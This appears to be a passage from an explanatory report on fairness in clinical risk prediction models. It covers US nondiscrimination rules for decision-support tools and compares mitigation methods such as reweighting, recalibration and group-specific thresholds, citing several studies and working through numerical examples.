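Some sex adjustments have rested on weak evidence. The Cockcroft–Gault equation of 1976 estimates kidney function from age, weight and creatinine. Its developers used data from 249 men in Canadian hospitals, then multiplied the estimate by 0.85 for women, based on earlier research. Mohottige and colleagues note that doctors still use it to choose doses of cancer drugs. A coalition led by the National Kidney Foundation now recommends the 2021 equation for drug dosing as well, with an adjustment for body size.

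The male and female versions of the equation may also both be wrong for some transgender patients, because hormone treatment can change muscle mass and with it the level of creatinine. In the example above, the two versions give results 17 points apart. Cystatin C depends less on muscle mass, but measuring kidney function directly is best when a decision depends on the result.

A predictor for sex can reflect behaviour as well as biology, and the extra point for men in the CDC's diabetes test may reflect both. Sex predictors need the same checks as race predictors, even though they cause less offence.

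### What US law requires

The main US rule on these tools applies to hospitals, doctors and insurers rather than software developers. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, on "patient care decision support tools". The term covers any tool that supports a clinical decision, from a machine-learning model to a paper flowchart.

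The department's civil rights office explained the regulation in *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025). It has three parts:

- Organisations must not discriminate through their use of these tools. This has applied since July 5, 2024.
- They must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. This has applied since May 1, 2025.
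- They must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify. This has also applied since May 1, 2025.

The regulation does not ban race as a predictor. A hospital could keep using a race-based kidney equation if it made reasonable efforts to keep the equation from reducing Black patients' referrals or transplant listings, though switching to the race-free equation would be simpler. The office expects more of a large hospital with its own technology staff than of a small practice. It also calls race a "more suspect" input than age, which more often has a sound clinical purpose and may need little mitigation.

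The duty to search for risky tools depends on a tool's inputs, so it apparently would not cover a program like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied, which predicts costs without using race. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but the hospital might have no reason to check the program for it. But the office mentions pulse oximeters, which do not use a patient's race as an input, as devices that may need mitigation, so it may read the regulation more broadly than the wording suggests.

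On October 22, 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, to the extent that they expanded sex discrimination to include gender identity. The court did not strike down Section 92.210, and HHS confirmed in a June 2026 notice that the rest of the rule remains in force (Federal Register, 2026). HHS says it will continue to enforce protections based on race, colour, national origin, age, disability and the remaining aspects of sex discrimination. A transgender patient given the wrong version of a kidney equation would probably have a weaker complaint than before, because HHS can no longer rely on the rule's wider definition of sex discrimination.

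A separate change makes enforcement on race less certain. In July 2026 HHS ended liability for "disparate impact" under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. Disparate impact means a policy harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. The department will still consider statistical gaps as evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge, an association of aged-care providers, notes that the change applies only to Title VI, so it did not repeal Section 92.210.

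It could still influence how the department applies that section. When a race-free model misses more ill Black patients, the disparity is usually unintended, and officials who reject disparate impact as a ground for liability may be reluctant to pursue such a case. A race-aware model treats patients differently by design, so it may attract more scrutiny even when it is more accurate for every group. The July change also removed a provision that let organisations give special consideration to race to reach groups they had underserved, which could make future remedies like the kidney waiting-time credits harder to defend.

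HHS's priorities are unclear. In spring 2025 the American College of Radiology noted in *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* that HHS had taken down several of its online compliance guides and was reorganising. The department's June and July 2026 announcements do not mention decision tools. Hospitals still have to identify the tools that use race, sex or age and reduce the risks, but they have little indication of what HHS would now consider a violation.

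## Methods for reducing the differences, and their costs

Developers can change a model's errors by adding or removing race as a predictor, or by changing the data, the training, the scores or the threshold. Each method fixes only some faults, and three of them require the clinic to know which group a patient belongs to.

| Method | What changes | Fault it can repair | Fault it leaves | Patient's group needed in use? |
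|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted data collection | The people, predictors or labels in the data | Too few people from a group, weak predictors, a biased label | Conflicts caused by different disease rates | No |
| Reweighting and resampling | How much each person counts in training | A small group's lack of influence | Missing information, wrong labels | No |
| Separate models | The whole formula for each group | Predictors that work differently in each group | Small samples | Yes |
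| Fairness penalties and worst-group training | The goal of training | A model that favours the average over one group | Weak predictors, wrong labels | No |
| Group recalibration | Each group's risk scores | Scores that are too high or too low for a group | Poor ranking within the group | Yes |
| Group thresholds | The score at which a clinic acts | Unequal error rates | Wrong scores, poor ranking | Yes |

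### Collecting better data

Collecting data on more people is expensive, so developers need to know whether a group requires more people, better predictors or a different label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes AEquity, a test that uses a small pilot sample. A neural network learns to compress and rebuild the data for each group, and the researchers measure how quickly its error falls as the sample grows. If the groups are no harder to learn together than separately, developers collect equal numbers from each; otherwise, they concentrate on the disadvantaged group.

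Gulamali and colleagues tried this on chest X-rays, with a pilot of 512 Black and 512 White patients and a final training set of 30,000 images. They report that the racial gap in AUC shrank by 29% to 96.5% for nine findings. The changes behind those percentages can differ, as four of the nine findings show.

| Finding | AUC, White patients | AUC, Black patients | Reported cut in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
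| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.69 → 0.70 | 0.64 → 0.69 | 91% |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.75 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.79 | 60% |
| Pneumonia | 0.67 → 0.65 | 0.64 → 0.64 | 60% |
| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) | 0.67 → 0.63 | 0.65 → 0.61 | 29% |

The model improved a lot for Black patients on the first two findings. For pneumonia, the gap narrowed only because the model became worse for White patients, and for consolidation, the model became worse for everyone.

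They also used the test on NHANES data to predict deaths, and reported that it cut the racial gap in AUC by up to 80%. But they compared a model that predicted death within five years, trained on extra data from Black participants, with one that predicted death within one year, trained on the ordinary mix. Part of the improvement therefore comes from changing the label. The test was more clearly useful for choosing a label in insurance data. In a pilot of 1,024 patients, its results supported using chronic conditions rather than costs as the label, the same choice Obermeyer and colleagues had made after a much larger analysis.

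Collecting more data can also burden the people whose data is collected. Rolf and colleagues note that targeted collection can involve more surveillance or weak consent, and Gulamali and colleagues point to some communities' long-standing mistrust of researchers.

### Reweighting and resampling

If developers cannot collect more data, they can make some people count for more. A common method, called reweighing, gives each person this weight:

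weight = (group's share of the data × label's share of the data) / share with both

Suppose groups A and B are equal in size, and 10% of A and 20% of B are ill, so the overall rate is 15%. An ill member of A gets a weight of (0.5 × 0.15) / 0.05 = 1.5, and an ill member of B gets 0.75. After weighting, both groups appear to have a disease rate of 15%. Weighting helps if the recorded difference is false, but if it is real, a model that can tell the groups apart will overestimate risk in A and underestimate it in B.

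Resampling has a similar effect by copying some records or dropping others. Another version creates synthetic records by blending real ones. For example, a program might combine the records of a 50-year-old with a BMI of 30 and a 60-year-old with a BMI of 34 to create a 55-year-old with a BMI of 32. Copies and blends add no new information about the group, and a model may learn the peculiarities of the few real people behind them.

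Rolf and colleagues compared weighting with changing the mix of the training data. Weighting made little difference in two of their five datasets and increased the error in a third. It helped most when a group was almost absent from the data, but even then it helped less than a well-chosen mix. Large weights also make a model unstable. If a group is 30% of the population but 1% of the data, each member's data counts 30 times, including anything unusual about that person.

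In *Equitable Diabetes Diagnosis*, Ruback, Felix and Teles (2025) trained a logistic regression model on 251,467 BRFSS respondents to identify diabetes or prediabetes. Reweighing cut the gap in sensitivity between White and non-White people from 16.3 percentage points to 0.3. But the original model found only 18.6% of cases, so equal sensitivity at that level would help few people. Ruback and colleagues do not give each group's sensitivity, so the gap may have narrowed because sensitivity rose in one group or because it fell in the other. They also report the same accuracy, to six decimal places, with and without the weights. That is very unlikely if the weights changed enough predictions to close a 16-point gap, so one of the figures may be wrong.

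In *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025), Saini, Hernandez and colleagues used a search program to find the best sample weights for eleven datasets, two of them medical. These weights could give better trade-offs between fairness and accuracy than other weighting methods, but the size of the benefit depended strongly on whether the target was demographic parity or equal false negative rates.

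### Separate models and fine-tuning

With a separate model for each group, a predictor can have a different effect in each group. But each model is trained on fewer people, which is why error rates rose in every group when Chen and colleagues tried this.

Fine-tuning is a compromise between using one model for everyone and training a separate model for each group. Developers train one neural network on everyone, then continue training a copy of it on each group. *Using Under-Represented Subgroup Fine Tuning to Improve Fairness for Disease Prediction* (Wang, Bone and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with resampling and with separate models, using heart disease data from 304 people, 97 of them women.

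| Method | Sensitivity, men | Sensitivity, women | Accuracy, men | Accuracy, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 67% | 86% | 78% | 95% |
| Fine-tuning | 79% | 77% | 80% | 84% |
| Resampling | 81% | 78% | 83% | 86% |
| Separate models | 73% | 77% | 81% | 75% |

All three methods detected more of the ill men and fewer of the ill women. The test data included about 20 women, so the fall in accuracy for women from 95% to 84% amounts to about two people.

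Wang and colleagues also created synthetic records for predicting dementia. Fewer than 1% of the people in these records were Native American. The single model detected 31% of cases in that group, as did separate models. Resampling raised this to 35% and fine-tuning to 51%. Fine-tuning also raised sensitivity for White people, from 48% to 53%. The result suggests that a very small group can benefit from what a model has learned from everyone else's data, but real records may be less orderly than synthetic ones.

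### Fairness penalties and worst-group training

Ordinary training minimises the average error. Developers can add a penalty for differences between groups, so that training minimises

average error + λ × difference between groups

The number λ sets the strength of a penalty for differences between groups, and so how much accuracy the developers will give up to reduce them. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* tested six such penalties, each at ten strengths, on 25 combinations of hospital or insurance database, outcome and patient characteristic. The penalties usually reduced the difference they targeted. But with few exceptions, stronger penalties for unequal error rates made the model worse within every group. In one case, the strongest penalty for unequal scores between ill men and ill women increased that difference.

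The most encouraging exception was a penalty for violating demographic parity. It raised the AUC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69 in predicting which Stanford patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The test data included only about 45 Black patients who returned, so the improvement could be due to chance.

Worst-group training concentrates on whichever group currently has the largest error and sets no target for the gap between groups. In the two image datasets Rolf and colleagues used, it reduced groups' errors more than weighting did.

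*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared an ordinary model with worst-group training, separate models for each group and balanced sampling. The study predicted deaths, long stays and readmissions in three hospital databases, the largest with 212,140 patients. The alternatives rarely improved on the ordinary model for every group. Balanced sampling roughly halved the calibration error for Black patients in one task, and separate models improved calibration for patients under 45. When patients were grouped by age, worst-group training lowered the AUC, particularly for younger patients.

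Pfohl and colleagues conclude that better predictions for a group may require more data or better measurements. None of their prediction tasks concerned diabetes or heart disease, and methods have developed since 2021. Still, their conclusion is consistent with the division of error into noise, bias and variance, because a new training goal can reduce bias but cannot supply a missing predictor.

### Recalibrating each group

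Group recalibration leaves the model alone and corrects its scores. A hospital compares predicted risks with what happened to its recent patients, separately for each group, then adjusts the scores to match. Suppose a model's scores are right for group A but too low for group B:

| People | Original score | True risk | Ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: 600 | 5% | 5% | 30 |
| Group A: 300 | 8% | 8% | 24 |
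| Group A: 100 | 26% | 26% | 26 |
| Group B: 600 | 4% | 6% | 36 |
| Group B: 300 | 8% | 12% | 36 |
| Group B: 100 | 20% | 30% | 30 |

The model predicted 68 cases in group B and there were 102, so the hospital multiplies that group's scores by 102/68, or 1.5. The clinic offers a blood test to anyone with a score of 10% or more. Before the correction, it tested 100 members of group B, and now it also tests the 300 whose scores have risen from 8% to 12%. Of these, 36 are ill and gain a chance of diagnosis, while 264 are healthy and have a needless test. The 10% threshold implies that nine needless tests offset the benefit of finding one case, so the net benefit of the extra tests is 36 − 264/9, or about seven cases per 1,000 people.

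In group A, sensitivity stays at 33% and the false positive rate at 8%. In group B, sensitivity rises from 29% to 65% and the false positive rate from 8% to 37%. The gap between the groups, measured by the equalised odds difference, widens from 3 percentage points to 32, although no patient in group A is worse off and group B's scores are now right.

Roy and colleagues tested recalibration on synthetic patients with 16 diseases. They created three populations of 12,000 people for each disease, which gave 48 runs, and compared patients by type of insurance. Recalibration reduced the average calibration error in 33 runs. It reduced the equalised odds difference in 19 runs, increased it in 28 and left it unchanged in one. That difference changed little on average, but results varied widely between runs.

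Recalibration cannot improve the ranking of patients within a group, because it normally keeps them in the same order. It also needs enough recent cases from each group, as the statin test showed when recalibration made the scores of high-risk Black men worse.

Multicalibration extends recalibration to many overlapping groups. A program searches for any group, such as women or Black women over 65, whose observed risk at a given score differs from the prediction by more than a set tolerance. It corrects that group's scores and repeats the search until it finds none. Suppose a model gives everyone a risk of 10%, but the true risk is 13% for Black women and White men and 7% for Black men and White women. If the four groups are equal in size, recalibrating by race and then by sex changes nothing, because the average is 10% for each race and each sex. Multicalibration would find the four errors.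 It still depends on accurate labels, and in very small groups it may correct for chance differences.

### Moving each group's threshold

A clinic that wants equal error rates can instead set a different threshold for each group. After the recalibration above, it has two simple options:

| Policy | Sensitivity, A | Sensitivity, B | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
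| 10% threshold for both | 33% | 65% | 8% | 37% |
| Lower group A's to 8% | 63% | 65% | 38% | 37% |
| Raise group B's to 15% | 33% | 29% | 8% | 8% |

Lowering group A's threshold finds 24 more ill people but sends 276 more healthy people for a test. Raising group B's threshold spares 264 healthy people a test, but 36 ill people also miss out on one. If 10% is the right threshold for both groups, the net harm of each option is equivalent to missing about seven more cases per 1,000 people in the group whose threshold moves. Both options make the groups' error rates nearly equal, so an audit of equalised odds would rate them almost the same.

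Setting a separate threshold for each group is the most reliable way to reduce the equalised odds difference. In Roy and colleagues' experiments, this reduced the difference in all 48 runs, from an average of 51 percentage points to 22. They applied the thresholds to recalibrated scores and required overall accuracy to stay at or above 96% of its original level. The patients were synthetic, and the remaining gap was large.

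Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, tested several corrections on models that identified which of 442,067 BRFSS respondents had reported a past heart attack. With one threshold for everyone, the main model found 75.4% of cases among women and 89.0% among men. The table gives averages over five repetitions.

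| Method | Overall sensitivity | Overall false positive rate | Sex gap in sensitivity | Sex gap in false positive rate | Sex gap in positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 84.8% | 32.1% | 12.8 points | 14.1 points | 3.8 points |
| Separate thresholds | 85.1% | 33.7% | 1.3 points | 0.7 points | 7.0 points |
| Reweighing | 84.8% | 33.8% | 0.9 points | 0.4 points | 6.9 points |
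| Deleting the model's sex terms | 85.0% | 35.2% | 4.3 points | 6.4 points | 8.3 points |

Separate thresholds and reweighing worked about equally well, but both added about 16 false positives per 1,000 people who had not had a heart attack. They also almost doubled the gap in positive predictive value, which matters because only about 14% of flagged people had had a heart attack. Deleting the sex terms worked less well and caused the most false positives.

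Bin Tareaf and colleagues reduced the largest gap in sensitivity between racial and ethnic groups from 24 percentage points to 8 with little increase in false positives. The largest gap between age bands was 60 points, and closing it caused many more false positives. The study is a good test of the corrections, but the model has little practical use because it predicts whether people have had a heart attack, which they can report themselves.

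Using separate thresholds for each group can also fail to narrow gaps among new patients. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) tested this method on models that predict whether patients will stay in treatment for opioid addiction. The separate thresholds narrowed the racial gap in false positive rates for three models but widened it to 14.9 percentage points for a fourth, a neural network.

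### The objection from levelling down

Raising group B's threshold in the example makes the groups more equal by finding fewer of group B's cases, and nobody in group A benefits. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this "levelling down" in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. They object to it when the loss to the better-served group does not help the other, arguing that it causes avoidable harm and shows a lack of concern for the people affected. They also argue that it conflicts with many theories of justice, such as prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worst off, and sufficientarianism, which holds that everyone should have enough.

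In the experiments above, penalties for unequal error rates in hospital models made predictions worse in every group, and the AUC for consolidation on X-rays fell for both Black and White patients. The corrections in the heart attack study aimed to bring both sexes to the overall sensitivity of about 85%, which raised women's sensitivity by roughly ten points and lowered men's by about four. The clinic could instead have lowered only the women's threshold.

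A fall in one group's sensitivity can have benefits. Raising the men's threshold spares some healthy men a false alarm, which could be worth having if the next step were risky. It also partly offsets the extra false alarms among women, which keeps the total number of tests down. When a programme has limited places, detecting fewer cases in one group may be what frees places for the other, and Mittelstadt and colleagues' objection does not cover that case. People can still disagree about whether the exchange is fair, but that is a disagreement about who should get a scarce service.

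Some corrections improve predictions for both groups being compared. Targeted data improved the AUC for edema in both racial groups, and fine-tuning raised sensitivity for both White and Native American people in the synthetic dementia data. Other corrections narrow the gap by making predictions worse for the group that had the better ones. To tell the two kinds apart, an auditor needs each group's results from before and after the correction, which Ruback and colleagues' report does not provide.

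Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with a minimum standard for every group, which they call "levelling up". If a clinic required a sensitivity of at least 60%, it could lower group A's threshold to 8% and would have no reason to raise group B's, which is the worst response to a gap. However, the 276 healthy members of group A would still have needless tests, and someone would have to justify choosing 60%. A minimum standard makes most sense when the follow-up test is cheap and safe, or when developers can meet the standard with better data.

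### When the patient's group is unknown

Separate models, group recalibration and group thresholds all need the patient's group to make a prediction. Age and sex are usually on record, but race often is not. It was missing for 6% of the Californian patients on whom Yan and colleagues tested PREVENT. If a hospital corrects scores by race, a member of group B with no recorded race keeps the old score of 8% and misses a test that the corrected score of 12% would have triggered. Guessing race from a name or address would add new errors. Reweighting and fairness penalties use race only during training, so the resulting model can be applied to patients whose race is not recorded.

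The law may also rule out some corrections. The US regulation on decision tools does not ban race as an input, but a separate threshold for each race is harder to defend than a race term that makes scores more accurate, because separate thresholds can give two patients with the same estimated risk different care based only on race. Roy and colleagues say that group thresholds need explicit legal, ethical and clinical oversight.

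### Moving a correction to another hospital

A correction estimated on one set of patients may not fit others. Suppose a second hospital adopts the corrected model, but the original scores were already right for its members of group B. Multiplying those scores by 1.5 would send 300 people with a true risk of 8% for a test, with the same net loss of about seven cases per 1,000.

A correction made at one hospital may not work at another, depending on how the hospitals differ. If the disease is more common at the second hospital but presents the same way (label shift), group-specific thresholds still equalise error rates, but recalibrated scores are too low. If the second hospital's patients are, for instance, older, but patients with the same characteristics have the same risk at both hospitals (covariate shift), accurate scores stay accurate but error rates change.

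Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied their 2022 models unchanged to 430,755 people surveyed in 2023, and AUCs differed by no more than 0.002. This is good evidence that a model's ability to rank people by risk can last from one year to the next in the same survey, but it does not show whether a correction to the threshold still works.

The second hospital therefore has to measure the gap again, and few hospitals have enough patients to do so precisely. Roy and colleagues estimate the smallest gap in sensitivity that an audit has an 80% chance of detecting as

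2.8 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) / n)

Here n is the number of ill people in the smallest group, and p is the share of them whom the model flags, which the researchers set at 30%. Detecting a five-point gap takes about 1,300 ill people in each group. The researchers estimated that this requires about 8,000 people per group, ill and healthy combined, but their simulations gave a 73% chance of detection at that size, not 80%. The typical group in their test data had 308 people. For age, they measured an equalised odds difference of 11 points, but the smallest detectable gap was 33, so the audit could not show whether the model treated age groups differently.

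Hospitals can also monitor for gaps between groups that appear later. Roy and colleagues simulated a gradual decline in sensitivity for patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Their monitor detected the decline in 40 of 48 runs, after an average of about 3,000 patients. But all 27 false alarms came from one of the three sets of simulated populations, and seven of the eight missed declines came from another. A hospital that copies another's alarm settings could therefore get many false alarms, or no alarm when a correction stops working.
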